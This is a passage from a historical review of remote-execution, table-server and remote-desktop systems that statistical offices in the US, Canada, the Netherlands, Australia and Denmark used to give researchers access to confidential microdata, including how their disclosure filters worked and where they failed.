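In its first five years ANDRE served 45 analysts and ran more than 10,000 programs, about as many as LISSY ran in three or four months. Users had to submit a research proposal, sign an affidavit and pay $500 a month, or $1,000 for a file of 130,000 records or more. Building a new file cost at least another $500. A place in the research data centre cost $200 a day, so ANDRE was cheaper for anyone who needed more than a couple of days, even without counting travel costs.

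The file-building charge paid for one of ANDRE's better protections. Staff usually prepared a separate dataset for each project, with only the variables and cases needed for the approved proposal, and users couldn't open each other's datasets. By 2012 NCHS also told researchers, in *Remote Access*, to send only code related to their approved analysis plan. A word scanner can hardly detect whether a regression falls outside a plan, but a researcher approved to study contraception can't study drug use with a file that has no drug variables.

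In 2004 staff read every program and result during a new user's first week. After that week, jobs ran automatically, and ANDRE allowed each one an hour of running time and 1.5 MB of output. By 2012 the output limit was about 5 MB, because most email systems could not carry more. Each user could have only one job at a time, and ANDRE deleted any job that arrived before the last one had finished, without telling the sender. This made the service fairer to other subscribers and must also have slowed anyone trying to probe the filters with hundreds of variations. NCHS threatened to suspend anyone who tried to get around the filters.

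ANDRE was popular with the centre's researchers. By early 2009 more than half of them worked remotely at some stage, according to NCHS, and staff were reviewing a random sample of jobs. When staff found a problem, they withheld the output and changed the system to prevent a repeat. According to NCHS's *Disclosure Review Policies and Procedures*, results still came back within hours, compared with five days for researchers on site and three weeks for those at the Census Bureau's centres.

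But the system was expensive to run. In *NCHS Remote Data Access Systems*, Meyer (2015) described it as hard to maintain because every project needed new data and the system needed software engineers. It also only ever supported SAS and SUDAAN, a package for survey data, so users of Stata or R had to travel to use the data.

NCHS dropped ANDRE within the next six years. *NCHS Virtual Data Enclave (VDE) Project Overview* (Russell, 2022) lists the current ways to access NCHS data, which include a remote desktop, marked as new, but not ANDRE. FedScoop's *National Center for Health Statistics targeting fall launch of virtual data enclave* reported that Russell, the director of the research data centre, was by then explaining that researchers in New Mexico had to go to another state to use restricted data. ANDRE had made such trips unnecessary from 1998. Its cost and narrow choice of software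 seem the most likely reasons NCHS dropped it, since the published record contains no sign of a breach.

### Canada and the Netherlands read the output by hand

Statistics Canada had staff do the work that NCHS did with software. Researchers had complained that the public-use files lacked detail and did not let them calculate exact variances, which measure how far a survey estimate might be off. Calculating an exact variance requires knowing which respondents came from the same sampled neighbourhood, and including that in a public file would help people locate them. From 2001, researchers could email programs in SAS, SPSS, Stata and other formats. Staff ran them on the full files inside the agency's internal network, read the output and returned it in one or two working days.

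The rules varied by survey. Where a public-use file existed, Statistics Canada would not release individual records, minimum and maximum values, or the location of sampled households. The public file was probably part of the reason, because someone could match an exact maximum income from the confidential data to a row in that file and learn more than the row already showed.

Use of the busiest survey, the National Population Health Survey, fell from 99 programs a month in 2001 to 40 in 2002. Rowland does not explain the fall. Some researchers may have moved to the research data centres that were opening at Canadian universities, where they could see the records and did not have to wait two days to discover a mistake. An income survey with its own retrieval system received 160 requests in about fifteen months. Even the busiest survey received only two to five programs per working day, so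 manual review was practical.

In 2002, Statistics Netherlands started a pilot in which it also read everything. The main user was the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment, which tested SPSS programs on a sample and then emailed them to be run on a file of more than a million records about social benefits. Statistics Netherlands accepted every SPSS command and refused only extracts of individual records. It deliberately kept the arrangements simple; for example, it acknowledged each email by telephone.

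Accepting every command suited the office's aim of finding out what users would ask for, since a blocklist would have removed some requests before anyone could study them. Staff could leave the input open because they knew the user and checked each result before releasing it. They planned to use what they learned to build automatic output filters, beginning with simple frequency tables and cross-tabulations. The rules would take account of how sensitive a variable was and whether a result could single out a small group.

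In 2003 the service opened to all Dutch ministries, but the automation did not go as planned. Three years later, in *A Strategy for Controlled and Secure Access to Microdata at Statistics Netherlands*, ten Bosch and Hoeve (2006) wrote that checking results could not easily be automated, because the checker had to know the research field and interpret the results intelligently. Researchers had made only limited use of remote execution in the previous two years, while visits to Statistics Netherlands' secure rooms kept growing. By then the office was testing a remote desktop.

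### What filters can and cannot do

Barry Schouten, who also reported on the Dutch pilot, and Marc Cigrang used LISSY as their example in *Remote Access Systems for Statistical Analysis of Microdata*. LISSY filters each program before it runs and the output afterwards. The input filter is needed to stop a program from damaging the machine or filling its disk, and the output filter is needed to count how many people each figure is based on.

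ANDRE's history shows how much input and output filters depend on each other. Software had to clean the log after a job ran because the input filter could not detect in advance that a typing mistake would print a record. The output filter could check counts only because the input filter had made SAS print them.

Regression can get confidential data past checks on both the program and its output more easily than tables can. The German paper *Remote Access* says that enthusiasm for remote execution cooled when statisticians noticed such problems, and it warns about saturated models, which have a separate coefficient for every combination of categories. Suppose only one household in a valley has six or more people, and its income is €93,250. A researcher who regresses income on household size, with people living alone as the baseline, gets a constant of €27,300 and a coefficient of €65,950 for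 the largest households, which add up to that household's income. The program uses a standard command, and the output contains no table cell with a count of one for a filter to detect. A statistical office can prevent this by checking how many cases are behind each coefficient, but it has to anticipate the need for this check in every kind of model it allows.

Neither filter can stop complementary disclosure, because each checks one job at a time. Suppose a researcher asks for the average income of the 20 doctors in a county and gets $210,000. The next job leaves out one doctor who looks unusual, and the average for the other 19 is $205,000. Both groups meet a minimum size of ten, but 20 × $210,000 − 19 × $205,000 is $305,000, the missing doctor's income. Researchers often drop unusual cases for good statistical reasons, so the second job would not look suspicious to a reviewer who had never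 seen the first.

LISSY's traffic helps explain why Schouten and Cigrang feared that a complete automatic check would be too complex, slow or restrictive. Its 36,280 programs a year form about 658 million pairs, and a disclosure may require combining three or more results. The software could skip some comparisons, since a Swedish poverty rate reveals nothing about Canadian incomes, but it would first have to work out which people each free-form program had selected. LISSY also returned most jobs within minutes, so users would have noticed the delay caused by a long search through the archive.

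The restrictiveness is harder to fix. Every answer narrows what the office can safely release next, so a system that tracked all past answers would refuse more requests over time. A doctoral student might be denied an ordinary average because another user had requested a similar one in 1998. If the office tracked only each user's own requests, two users could get around the limits by sharing their results.

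Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had proposed a linear programming check for the Census Bureau's table server. It treats each released total as an equation and finds the highest and lowest values that a hidden cell could have. If the range is too narrow, the system refuses the query. On ANDRE's family table, the check would have found a range of 0 to 1 for the families of two and flagged it as too narrow. But that table has only four unknowns, and Rowland reports that the method proved too complex to put into practice on the Bureau's system.

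Disclosure is easier to control when users can ask fewer questions. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences built a prototype for the Department of Agriculture with data on fertiliser use from 30,500 farms. Half of the counties had too little data to publish safely, so the software merged them with their neighbours into "supercounties". Users could choose only a state, a crop and a type of fertiliser, and the system kept a database of past queries to detect risky combinations of them. The department wanted to use the system but had not found the money. Gomatam, Karr and colleagues (2003), in *Data Dissemination and Disclosure Limitation in a World Without Microdata*, extended the idea to servers that return only regressions and use numerical measures of risk and usefulness to decide which queries to answer. Schouten and Cigrang's pessimism therefore applies mainly to systems like LISSY,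 where users can write any program they like.

### Rowland's verdict in 2003

Rowland concluded that offices handled disclosure from single results better than disclosure from combinations of results. Rowland based this on descriptions of the filters, mostly from the offices that ran them, not on attempts to break them. ANDRE's family table suggests that a determined attempt would have found gaps in how the filters handled single results too.

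Researchers used the remote systems much less than public-use files on CD-ROM or research data centres. Rowland attributed this partly to habit and partly to choices the offices had made, such as restricting who could apply and offering less detailed files than research data centres did. Remote users avoided travelling, but they could not see the records and often got less detail.

Entry conditions seem to have mattered a good deal. The National Research Council's *Expanding Access to Research Data* (2005) compared ANDRE's user base of about 45 with the more than 500 people registered for the Census Bureau's table server, which was free and required no research proposal, though it had opened only in April 2003. Registering is easier than running a program, and only 119 people used the Census server in August 2003, its busiest month up to then, but that was still more than twice as many as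 ANDRE had served in five years.

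## The US Census Bureau's table servers, 2001 to 2016

Users of the Census Bureau's table servers picked variables, categories and areas from menus, and the Bureau's software turned their choices into a query. Because users could not submit code, the servers avoided the trouble that macros and error messages had caused for ANDRE. The Bureau built two such systems. Experienced census users liked the first, Advanced Query. The Bureau intended the second, the Microdata Analysis System, for everyone, but had abandoned it by 2016 after about a decade of work.

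### Advanced Query

The U.S. Census Bureau published about 90% of the 1990 census results in print, according to its *American FactFinder System Requirements Study* (2002). For the 2000 census, its American FactFinder website had more than 1,100 ready-made tables. Advanced Query opened in April 2003 and let users design their own tables from the individual census records. Hawala, Zayatz and Rowland's paper *American FactFinder* describes how Advanced Query worked.

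The Bureau altered the records before anyone could query them. Staff merged rare categories and grouped the highest incomes. They also swapped some households, mainly ones that were unusual for their neighbourhood, with similar households in other neighbourhoods. Someone who isolated a single household in a table therefore couldn't be sure it was in the neighbourhood shown.

An input filter checked each request before it ran. A table could combine at most three variables, not counting the area and the group of people it covered. Each area needed a minimum population. The smallest areas available for questions put to everyone were block groups, which averaged 1,348 people. For the long questionnaire, which went to about one person in six, the smallest were census tracts, which averaged about 4,300. For larger areas, users could choose from longer lists of categories, for example of race.

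After the query ran, an output filter counted the people in each cell. The mean and median cell sizes had to reach minimums, and cells with exactly one person could make up only a limited share of the table. The Bureau kept these limits secret. If a table failed, the user received only a message that the Bureau had withheld it for confidentiality, and could then ask for less detail. ANDRE's family table gave away hidden cells because its totals were still visible. Withholding the whole table avoids that problem, but the user can lose a mostly harmless table because of a few sparse categories.

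These rules measured how sparse a table was as a whole, so they did not rule out cells with one person. Suppose a table has nine cells with 40 people each and one cell with a single person. The mean is 36.1, the median is 40, and only 10% of the cells have a count of one. This table could easily pass, and the Bureau relied on swapping to protect the person alone in a cell.

The Bureau had outsiders test the system's confidentiality protections and its usefulness. Specialists at Carnegie Mellon University called the protections "thoughtful and comprehensive". A contractor then had experienced users of census tables try the system, and about 90% of the tables they attempted fully or partly met their purpose. The contractor concluded that the filters frustrated some testers but were not a significant obstacle. The 90% figure may overstate the system's usefulness, since it includes tables that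 met only part of their purpose. The testers also knew from experience what census data could support, and a newcomer would probably have had more requests refused.

The Bureau never opened Advanced Query to the general public, partly because it feared that too many queries would shut the system down. Besides the testers, it admitted State Data Centers and Census Information Centers, which help the public use census data. This restriction helps explain why the system had so few users in its first months. It ran on weekdays from eight to eight. It logged how many tables the filters refused each day, but when Hawala and colleagues wrote, the managers had lacked the resources to analyse the logs.

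A review board had to approve almost everything the Bureau published, but Advanced Query's tables were exempt, according to *Disclosure Avoidance Practices and Research at the U.S. Census Bureau*. The system's filters usually determined whether a table was released. Users complained when the Bureau took the system down temporarily for changes. Freiman, Schar and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Evaluating a Remote Access System* that the system was available only briefly but that users strongly wanted its features.

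### A research data centre for the whole public

In 2005 the Bureau hired a contractor to build a prototype of the Microdata Analysis System, which would let people analyse detailed records without seeing them. The Bureau worried that as outside databases grew, it would have to remove more and more detail from its public-use files. In *The Current Stage of the Microdata Analysis System*, Lucero, Zayatz and colleagues (2011) compared the system to a research data centre for the entire public. They had in mind journalists, policy makers, teachers and students with fairly simple questions.

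The existing alternatives were slow and expensive. In 2007, academics typically paid $15,000 a year to use one of the Bureau's research data centres, according to Weinberg and colleagues. By 2016, a custom table from the American Community Survey, a large continuous survey of households, cost at least $3,000 and took at least eight weeks. Under the U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Review Board Rules/Requirements* (2004), the board had to review every such table and staff had to round every cell, so that any count from 1 to 7 became 4.

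The new system would be free to anyone with an internet connection. The Bureau planned to record the requests but not who made them, so unlike LIS, it could not threaten to ban users. No staff would monitor the requests either, so the software's rules had to provide all the protection.

Users could request tables, correlations and several kinds of regression. A regression model could have up to 20 explanatory variables but could not include every combination of their categories, which ruled out the saturated models that had worried German statisticians. If a category had too few people, the software merged it into the baseline group. Users could transform a numeric variable only by taking its square, square root or logarithm, because other transformations might single out an extreme value.

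The software also withheld a regression that fitted too well. If a formula predicts income almost perfectly from age, occupation and schooling, anyone who knows those three facts about a neighbour can calculate the neighbour's income.

Researchers also look at residuals to judge whether a model fits the data. Real residuals would have revealed too much, so the system plotted artificial ones. It started each point from the general pattern of the real residuals, shifted it by the deviation of a similar real record, and added random noise. Users could see whether the model fit older people poorly, for example, without learning anyone's income.

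The menus left little room for exploring the data. Lucero, Freiman and colleagues (2011) admitted in *The Microdata Analysis System at the U.S. Census Bureau* that the limited range of analyses was a weakness, and the only remedy they saw was to add more ready-made analyses.

### Limits on choosing a group

Much of the design concerned which people a user could select. *Recent Work on the Microdata Analysis System at the Census Bureau* (Lucero, Singh and Zayatz, 2009) describes a prototype in which users could define a group with at most four variables and at most eight categories of each. The group had to contain at least 75 records. The software also cross-tabulated the chosen variables and refused the request if, for example, any row or column of a two-way table added up to one or two people.

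Users could combine groups, but each group had to meet the minimum size on its own. In one example, a user asks for women earning $28,501 to $39,500 together with men earning $62,001 to $120,000. The combined group has 159 people, well above the minimum, but the system refuses the request because only 60 of them are men. Without this check, a user could get a small group past the minimum by attaching it to a large one.

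Continuous variables such as income needed another restriction. If users could set their own limits, they could request two groups whose limits differed by a dollar, and any difference between the results would come from the few people in between. The system therefore offered only fixed ranges with a minimum number of people in each. A user interested in incomes around $46,000 might have to use the range from $45,000 to $53,000.

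The Bureau compared several ways of setting these cutpoints. Ranges of equal width must be wide to capture enough people at the sparse top of the income scale, which makes them too coarse in the middle, where most people are. Splitting the sorted records in half repeatedly until each range was close to the minimum size looked like the most promising alternative in 2009, but it can make ranges too narrow. Lucero and colleagues applied it to the values 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5 and 6 with a minimum of two records per range. Three of the four ranges contained only one value, so anyone who knew that a record was in one of those three would know its exact value.

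### The Drop q Rule

Fixed ranges do not prevent complementary disclosure, since two permitted groups may still differ by one person. The Drop q Rule made such comparisons unreliable by removing a small number (q) of randomly chosen records from every requested group before the calculation.

Suppose a village has 20 residents, one of whom is not a citizen. (The real system would have refused such a small group.) A user requests employment figures for all the residents and then for the citizens only:

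| | Working | Not working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Citizens only | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The difference shows that the non-citizen is out of work. Now suppose the software first removes two people from the larger group and four from the smaller:

| | Working | Not working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents, two removed | 11 | 7 | 18 |
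| Citizens only, four removed | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The difference no longer describes the non-citizen. Removing four people badly distorts the results for a group of 19 but would hardly matter in a group of a thousand.

The software removed the same people whenever anyone requested the same group. Otherwise a user could have repeated the request many times and averaged away the randomness. The software didn't need to store a list of removed people for every possible group, because it could recalculate the random choice from the group's members.

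The Bureau had to revise the rule more than once. The prototype always removed two records, and Lucero and colleagues found in 2009 that this worked well only if people were spread fairly evenly across the table. A comparison succeeded about 3% of the time in one evenly spread table with eight cells, but about 93% of the time in another table where 98% of people were in a single cell.

The second figure is so high because all four removed records, two from each group, usually came from the big cell and cancelled out. The chance of this is 0.9814⁴, or about 93%. Even when the software removed 20 records from each group, the comparison succeeded 49% of the time.

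The Bureau then made the number of removed records random as well. A comparison could then succeed only if both groups lost the same number of records. If the software removed any number from two to seven with equal probability, that would happen one time in six.

A later version, used in the village example, chose the number of records to remove so that the size of the remaining group was always a multiple of three. Two multiples of three can't differ by one or two, so comparing two groups could never show a difference of exactly one person. The rule still gave little protection to a small area in a request that also covered a much larger one, because nearly all the removed records came from the larger area. The Bureau responded by restricting which areas users could combine.

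Outside testing suggests that the system needed something like the Drop q Rule. Specialists from Carnegie Mellon ran large numbers of queries on a version without the rule and found several cases where comparisons exposed individual records. Yet the Bureau's papers from 2015 and 2016 no longer mention it. They describe a tables-only system protected mainly by Advanced Query's three rules: the minimum mean, the minimum median and the limit on cells with one person. The Bureau had brought back the minimum mean even though Advanced Query's staff had found that it never blocked a table the other rules would have passed.

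### The 2016 evaluation

Freiman and colleagues tested these rules on the American Community Survey for 2009 to 2013, the Bureau's largest demographic survey dataset. They wanted to know whether the rules protected individual respondents and how often users would receive the table they requested.

For the first question, they looked for respondents who were the only person of their sex and age group in their census tract's sample. They found 12,420 in tracts where the table of sex by age passed the rules. They then simulated comparisons between permitted tables to see how many of 21 other characteristics, such as poverty or veteran status, they could work out for each of these people.

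How much the team could recover depended on which cells the filter checked. If a user asked for the veteran status of men, for example, the filter could check only the cells for men or the whole table of veteran status by sex. When it checked only the requested cells, the team could recover between three and 17 characteristics of each person, with an average of 9.5. When it checked the whole table, they usually recovered none and never more than four.

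The stricter reading still left gaps in protection. In *Developing and Testing the Microdata Analysis System*, Freiman, Lauger and colleagues had reported in 2015 that they could recover at least one characteristic for 3,228 of the 12,420 people, about a quarter. When they started from sex and marital status instead of sex and age, 24,441 people were alone in a category, and they could recover at least one characteristic for more than half of them.

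Merging the riskiest age groups reduced the number of people exposed by 79%. But staff would have had to repeat that work for every combination of variables, and anyone who needed a cutoff at age 20 or 85 would have lost it.

An outsider would have found this harder than the Bureau's staff did, because the staff could see the unweighted records. A user would see only weighted figures, in which one respondent usually stands for several people, and swapping might have moved the record from another place. But an intruder might already know who was unusual in a neighbourhood, and software can try thousands of requests. The test also started from only two pairs of characteristics. It shows that leaks were possible, but not how often real users would have found them.

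The evidence on usefulness is stronger. The team built 496 tables from one, two or three variables and ran them for every state, county and census tract:

- For states, most tables passed, although a noticeable minority failed as tables approached 100 cells.
- For counties, tables with 20 cells failed more often than they passed, and those with 40 or more failed far more often.
- For census tracts, only about a third of tables with around ten cells passed, and those with more than 40 almost never did.

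A table of sex by ten age groups already has twenty cells before the user adds the variable they are interested in. More than three quarters of the three-variable tables passed in fewer than 20% of tracts.

Users who built their own areas would have done even worse. A table for several tracts passed only if it would have passed for each tract separately, because otherwise a user could subtract one area from another to get a table that the system had refused. The 2015 paper gives these pass rates for neighbouring tracts in the same state:

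| Table | One tract | Two tracts | Three tracts | Four tracts | Five tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (14 groups) | 97% | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| Race (7 groups) | 41% | 20% | 11% | 6% | 4% |

The age table did better even though it had twice as many cells. Ages are spread fairly evenly, while in many neighbourhoods most people belong to one or two racial groups and the other cells are nearly empty. Merging small areas normally makes a table safer because each cell then has more people in it, but under this rule merging made refusal more likely. Yet one of the system's attractions was that it let users build their own areas.

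The team tried 11 settings for each of four rules, in every combination, to see whether any would improve the balance. They compared the share of tables released with the share of one-person cells those tables contained. For some simple types of table, withholding a few tables would have avoided nearly all the risk. For age by race in census tracts, one-person cells were spread so evenly that no setting helped much. When the team used only one rule, whether the minimum mean, median or population, the tables released under strict settings had slightly more one-person cells than a random selection would have had.

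These rules often failed to strike a good balance even where one was possible. Only about one tract in 100 had a one-person cell in the table showing whether people lived in households or in institutions and other group quarters. The system could have withheld those few tables and released the rest, although each refusal would then have hinted that someone was alone in a category. The minimums for mean, median and population withheld many harmless tables and released many of the risky ones. Staff could have tailored the rules to each combination of variables, but that would have removed much of the benefit of automation.

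Freiman and colleagues concluded that a system producing tables from the survey's internal records could be neither useful enough nor safe enough. Looser rules would expose more people, and under tighter rules users would rarely receive the table they wanted. The Bureau stopped work on the system.

### Small areas and anonymous users

Much of the failure was due to geography, because the rules that allowed most tables for states blocked most tables for neighbourhoods. A service limited to large areas could have answered most requests, but the Bureau had less reason to build one because it already published files of individual records for areas of at least 100,000 people. In 2015 the team had considered merging tracts into "super-tracts", much as the fertiliser system had merged counties.

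Anonymity made the problem harder, though the evaluation did not measure by how much. Freiman and colleagues noted that systems such as LISSY, ANDRE and Statistics Canada's automated tables often offered more than the Bureau's would have, and that many of them approved users in advance or checked results before release. A researcher who has signed a contract has something to lose if they compare tables to expose a respondent. The Bureau had considered limiting the number of queries per user, but that would only have slowed an anonymous intruder.

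The menus prevented users from printing records or choosing an income range one dollar wide, but the simulated intruder did not need any forbidden operation. The intruder requested only ordinary tables of the kind the system was built to provide, and the disclosure came from subtracting one table from another. Named users could have done the same. Removing more commands from the menus would not have solved this unless the Bureau had removed the tables themselves.

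The evaluation covered only tables of counts protected mainly by refusal. It did not test the regression rules or the Drop q Rule, so it does not show whether small random changes to the results would have worked better than withholding them.

### Back to submitted code

The Bureau turned to protecting the data before anyone analysed them. It planned a tool to combine published figures for several areas and give exact margins of error, which users could not calculate themselves. For the 2020 census it adopted differential privacy, a method that adds measured amounts of random noise to published statistics. In slides about that census, the Bureau warned that every statistic reveals a little private information and that publishing too many accurate ones eventually reveals all the underlying data.

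Freiman and colleagues thought the most promising replacement for the Microdata Analysis System was synthetic data, which are artificial records generated by a statistical model of the real ones. The Bureau already offered two such files, one on household incomes and one on businesses. A model cannot preserve every pattern in the original data, so the Bureau warned that it could not guarantee results from the income file unless it had checked them. Researchers who wanted that check sent their code to the Bureau, which ran it on the confidential records.

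## Australia's RADL and the turn to remote desktops, 2001 to 2026

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) opened its Remote Access Data Laboratory (RADL) in April 2003, the same month the US Census Bureau opened Advanced Query. Researchers wrote their own programs for RADL, as they did for LISSY. The ABS later dropped RADL. Simple requests moved to menus, and experienced researchers got DataLab, a remote desktop where they can read the records. Denmark had chosen a remote desktop two years before RADL opened.

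### Thirty records for checking outliers

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) had been allowed to release individual records since February 1983. Users had to sign an undertaking not to identify anyone or pass the records on, and breaking it could bring a fine of up to $5,000, two years in prison or both. The ABS supplied the files on CD-ROM, with names removed and some details altered. By 2003 it feared that users could match the records with other databases. The undertaking forbade matching, but the ABS could hardly monitor how people used the discs.

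The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) therefore asked for legal advice. According to its *Access to ABS Microdata* (2003), the lawyers replied that a file did not have to withstand every determined attempt at identification, and that the ABS could reasonably assume users would keep their word. If identification still became likely, the ABS had to change how it released the data.

RADL was one such change. The full file stayed at the ABS, so users could not compare every household on it with a list of named people, as someone with a CD could. This let staff leave in more detail than on a CD, though they still altered the records of people so unusual that someone might recognise them.

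The ABS saw little harm in users looking at a few records, since the main danger was wholesale matching. Rowland quotes Dennis Trewin, then head of the ABS, as allowing users to download up to 30 records "to support outlier detection". If the average income in a small group looked far too high, for example, a user could check the largest incomes and might find that somebody had entered 9,999,999 for "not stated". LISSY and ANDRE users had to find such mistakes without seeing any rows. If the limit applied to each job, copying a file of 30,000 people would have taken 1,000 jobs, and the ABS kept every job and audited a proportion of them. Users also had to keep any output secure if it showed records.

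RADL at first accepted only SAS and SPSS. These were still the only packages named in the 2005 *Census Update* from the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), but Stata had been added by 2011. Accounts of the input filter differ. *Comparison of Two Remote Access Systems Recently Developed and Implemented in Australia* (O'Keefe, Gould and Churches, 2014) says the ABS had disabled some commands, functions and procedures, which describes a blocklist. *On-line Access of Micro-Data at the Australian Bureau of Statistics* (Tam, 2011) refers to a set of commands approved by the ABS, which sounds more like an allowlist. In 2003 the ABS said only that it restricted code as far as its automatic checks required.

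Those checks limited how many records and how much other output a user could receive without clearance. Automatic triggers flagged results for closer inspection. Trewin called the process largely automated, but eleven years later O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that ABS staff checked the results. Either the procedure had become stricter or the later description left out the automated checks.

The ABS could withdraw its files from anyone who broke the undertaking, and from that person's whole organisation. It reserved legal action for serious cases.

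The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) formally launched RADL in November 2003. According to the bureau's *Improved access to ABS data for researchers and analysts* (2003), RADL was open to approved users in universities, government and private firms, and offered more detailed versions of a health survey, a time use survey and the 2001 census than the CDs did. An agreement with the universities later gave their staff and students unlimited access to the ABS's files, which numbered nearly 150 by 2011.

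### What RADL's users complained about

The ABS consulted its users in 2009 and 2010. Tam, who worked there, reported that they wanted unrestricted use of the latest versions of SAS, SPSS and Stata. They also wanted results as quickly as on their own computers, where many of them analysed the CD files. Tam does not say how long they had to wait. Other users could not write code in any of the three languages.

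Users also asked for richer data, including more on businesses, surveys that follow the same people for years, and records linked from several sources.

About 60% of RADL's use was for tables. Writing SAS programs is a laborious way to produce a table, so the ABS planned to replace RADL with two menu systems, one for tables and one for regressions.

TableBuilder had already opened in 2009 with data from the 2006 census. It adds a small random amount to the cells, so it can produce nearly any table requested, whereas the US Census Bureau's table servers blocked tables that looked risky.

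The amount depends on which people are in the cell. Each record has a random number, called its key. Suppose four people in a cell have the keys 37, 81, 64 and 5. The keys add up to 187, and the software might use the last two digits, 87, to look up an adjustment of +1, so the published count is 5. Anyone who requests the same four people again gets 5 again, as under the US Census Bureau's Drop q Rule. Leaving out the person with key 81 changes the sum to 106, so the software looks up a different adjustment, perhaps −1, and publishes 2 for the remaining three people. Subtracting one table from the other then gives a difference of three people, although only one was left out.

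This solves much of the problem that ended the Microdata Analysis System, where simulated intruders subtracted one accurate table from another. But consistent noise can itself reveal information about a person. Suppose an intruder knows that exactly one doctor in a county was born abroad, and asks how many of the county's doctors are divorced, then how many of the Australian-born ones are. If the foreign-born doctor is not divorced, both cells contain the same people and the counts must match, so any difference shows that the doctor is divorced. If adjustments from −2 to +2 are all equally likely, the counts for a divorced doctor would differ 84% of the time.

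TableBuilder's random adjustments stop the cells from adding up to the totals, so a second routine restores the sums. Tam notes that this routine can change the same cell differently in different tables.

O'Keefe and colleagues reported in 2014 that TableBuilder had run successfully for several years. This is fairly good evidence that random changes can keep such a service useful, but the US Census Bureau had not tested them when it gave up on its own system in 2016.

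### DataAnalyser's rules for regressions

The second menu system, DataAnalyser, was scheduled to enter testing in mid-2014. It offered a fixed choice of regressions, left a few randomly chosen records out of each one, and added noise to the equations that the software solves to find the coefficients.

DataAnalyser also rejected any model in which a single record had too much leverage. Leverage measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly a record's own value affects the model's prediction for it. The invented valley has only one household of six or more people, so if a model has a separate coefficient for that size, the household has a leverage of 1 and the model predicts its income exactly. If there were two such households, each would have a leverage of one half. DataAnalyser also rejected models in which two records' combined leverage was too high, presumably because either household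 could subtract its own income from the pair's total to find the other's.

DataAnalyser replaced scatter plots with a grid of hexagons shaded by the number of people in each, and left out hexagons with too few people, while LIS's sample code for LISSY draws a point for every person.

The noise reduced accuracy only slightly. Tam reported that it raised the measures of error by between 0.1% and 1.1% in an early ABS test on three models of health survey data.

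DataAnalyser suited people who could not program, but it did not help those who had asked for all of SAS. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that the ABS might never anticipate every analysis its users would want.

### Denmark shows researchers the records

Statistics Denmark can link its registers of the whole population through identity numbers. Researchers had used these data at its offices since 1986, and in March 2001, after a pilot, the agency let them work from their own institutions.

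Thygesen (2003), in *Challenges for Traditional Approaches to Confidentiality Protection*, described the arrangement. Staff prepared a dataset for each project with only the data it needed and no names or identity numbers. The researcher logged in over an encrypted connection, using a device that generated passwords, and saw on screen a computer in Copenhagen that held the data. The researcher could use statistical packages freely on that computer and build new datasets. Results for export went into a special file, which the system emailed to the researcher every five minutes, so the researcher could receive them before anyone had looked at them. Staff logged and checked the emails, and contacted the researcher if a printout was too detailed.

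Statistics Denmark could do this because it had chosen its users carefully. It authorised only permanent research groups with a chief researcher and several colleagues, since sanctions would have had little effect on anyone else. A researcher who broke the rules would lose access for at least three years, and the whole group would lose its authorisation for a time. The group therefore had good reason to watch its members. Staff could also make unannounced visits, and researchers could not log in from home.

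By mid-March 2003 there were 43 authorised groups. Use grew sharply after December 2002, when the board decided that every dataset available in the office should also be available remotely. Thygesen expected the workplaces in the office to close soon. Business data remained more restricted, because anyone who knows an industry can recognise its largest firm even without the name.

Thygesen also explained why Statistics Denmark had not automated its protection of confidential data. Altering the data or results might distort the findings, but without alterations, users might get around the software by sending many requests.

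Other offices followed, with Statistics Sweden testing a similar system in 2003. Statistics Netherlands had tried remote execution and found that output checks needed someone who understood the research. By 2006 it was testing a remote desktop.

### DataLab takes over

Australia's health researchers had a remote desktop before the ABS did. The Sax Institute, a non-profit research organisation, built the Secure Unified Research Environment (SURE) for linked hospital, cancer and death records. Users could see every record and run any analysis. Files could leave only through a portal called the Curated Gateway, where a reviewer checked them. In 2014 that reviewer was normally the study's own chief investigator.

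The ABS designed DataLab in late 2015. Parker (2017), in *The DataLab of the Australian Bureau of Statistics*, described it as a real-time service for experienced users who wanted the full value of the data. Users could work in ABS offices or, in a trial, from elsewhere. Its data ranged from the old CD files to new linked data on firms, taxes and the census.

RADL was still running when Parker wrote in December 2017. It had probably closed by November 2021, since an Australian Bureau of Statistics page last updated that month lists TableBuilder and DataLab among the bureau's systems but neither RADL nor DataAnalyser. The most likely reason is that its users had better alternatives. DataLab included the files that had once been RADL's main attraction, ran current versions of R, SAS, Stata and Python, and had no command filter. People who wanted only a table could use TableBuilder.

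Linked data probably contributed to the move from RADL to remote desktops. In 2003 the ABS expected to offer linked files through RADL. But linking multiplies the number of odd records a researcher has to understand, and much more data is now linked. The Person Level Integrated Data Asset (PLIDA), which joins Australians' health, education, tax and benefit records, grew from nine datasets in 2017 to 168, according to the ABS's *2025-26 PLIDA Board Annual Report*.

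LISSY kept to submitted jobs throughout, since many of its suppliers had never agreed to let researchers see the records.

### The Five Safes

The ABS describes DataLab's controls using the Five Safes, a British framework that divides the decision about access into five questions. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Researcher Access to Microdata* (2017), the conclusions of a 2015 workshop in Melbourne, defines these questions in much the same terms as the table below. The table's other two columns apply them to Australia's two systems.

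| Safe | Question | RADL | DataLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is the purpose statistical and in the public interest? | Statistical use only | Approval of each project |
| People | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Signed undertakings | Undertakings and training |
| Settings | Do security arrangements prevent unauthorised access? | Records stay at the ABS, users send programs | Isolated virtual computers, users see records |
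| Data | How far do the data themselves limit the risk? | Altered, moderately detailed | From altered files to detailed linked records |
| Outputs | Could the results disclose anything about individuals? | Mostly automatic limits, some audits | Staff check everything before release |

Under the framework, stronger answers to the other questions can offset a weaker answer to one. DataLab's records are more revealing than RADL's and its users can read them, so the ABS is stricter about who uses them, for what purpose, and which results they can take out. A statistical office that considered only the data would have to remove the detail for everyone.

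The framework has no common scale for the five answers, so an office can't use it to work out how much training makes up for a given level of detail. Two offices can apply it to the same file and reach different decisions.

### The argument for trusting researchers

O'Keefe and colleagues put the choice into a formula, taken from a 1991 paper on samples of census records:

Pr(disclosure) = Pr(attempt) × Pr(disclosure | attempt)

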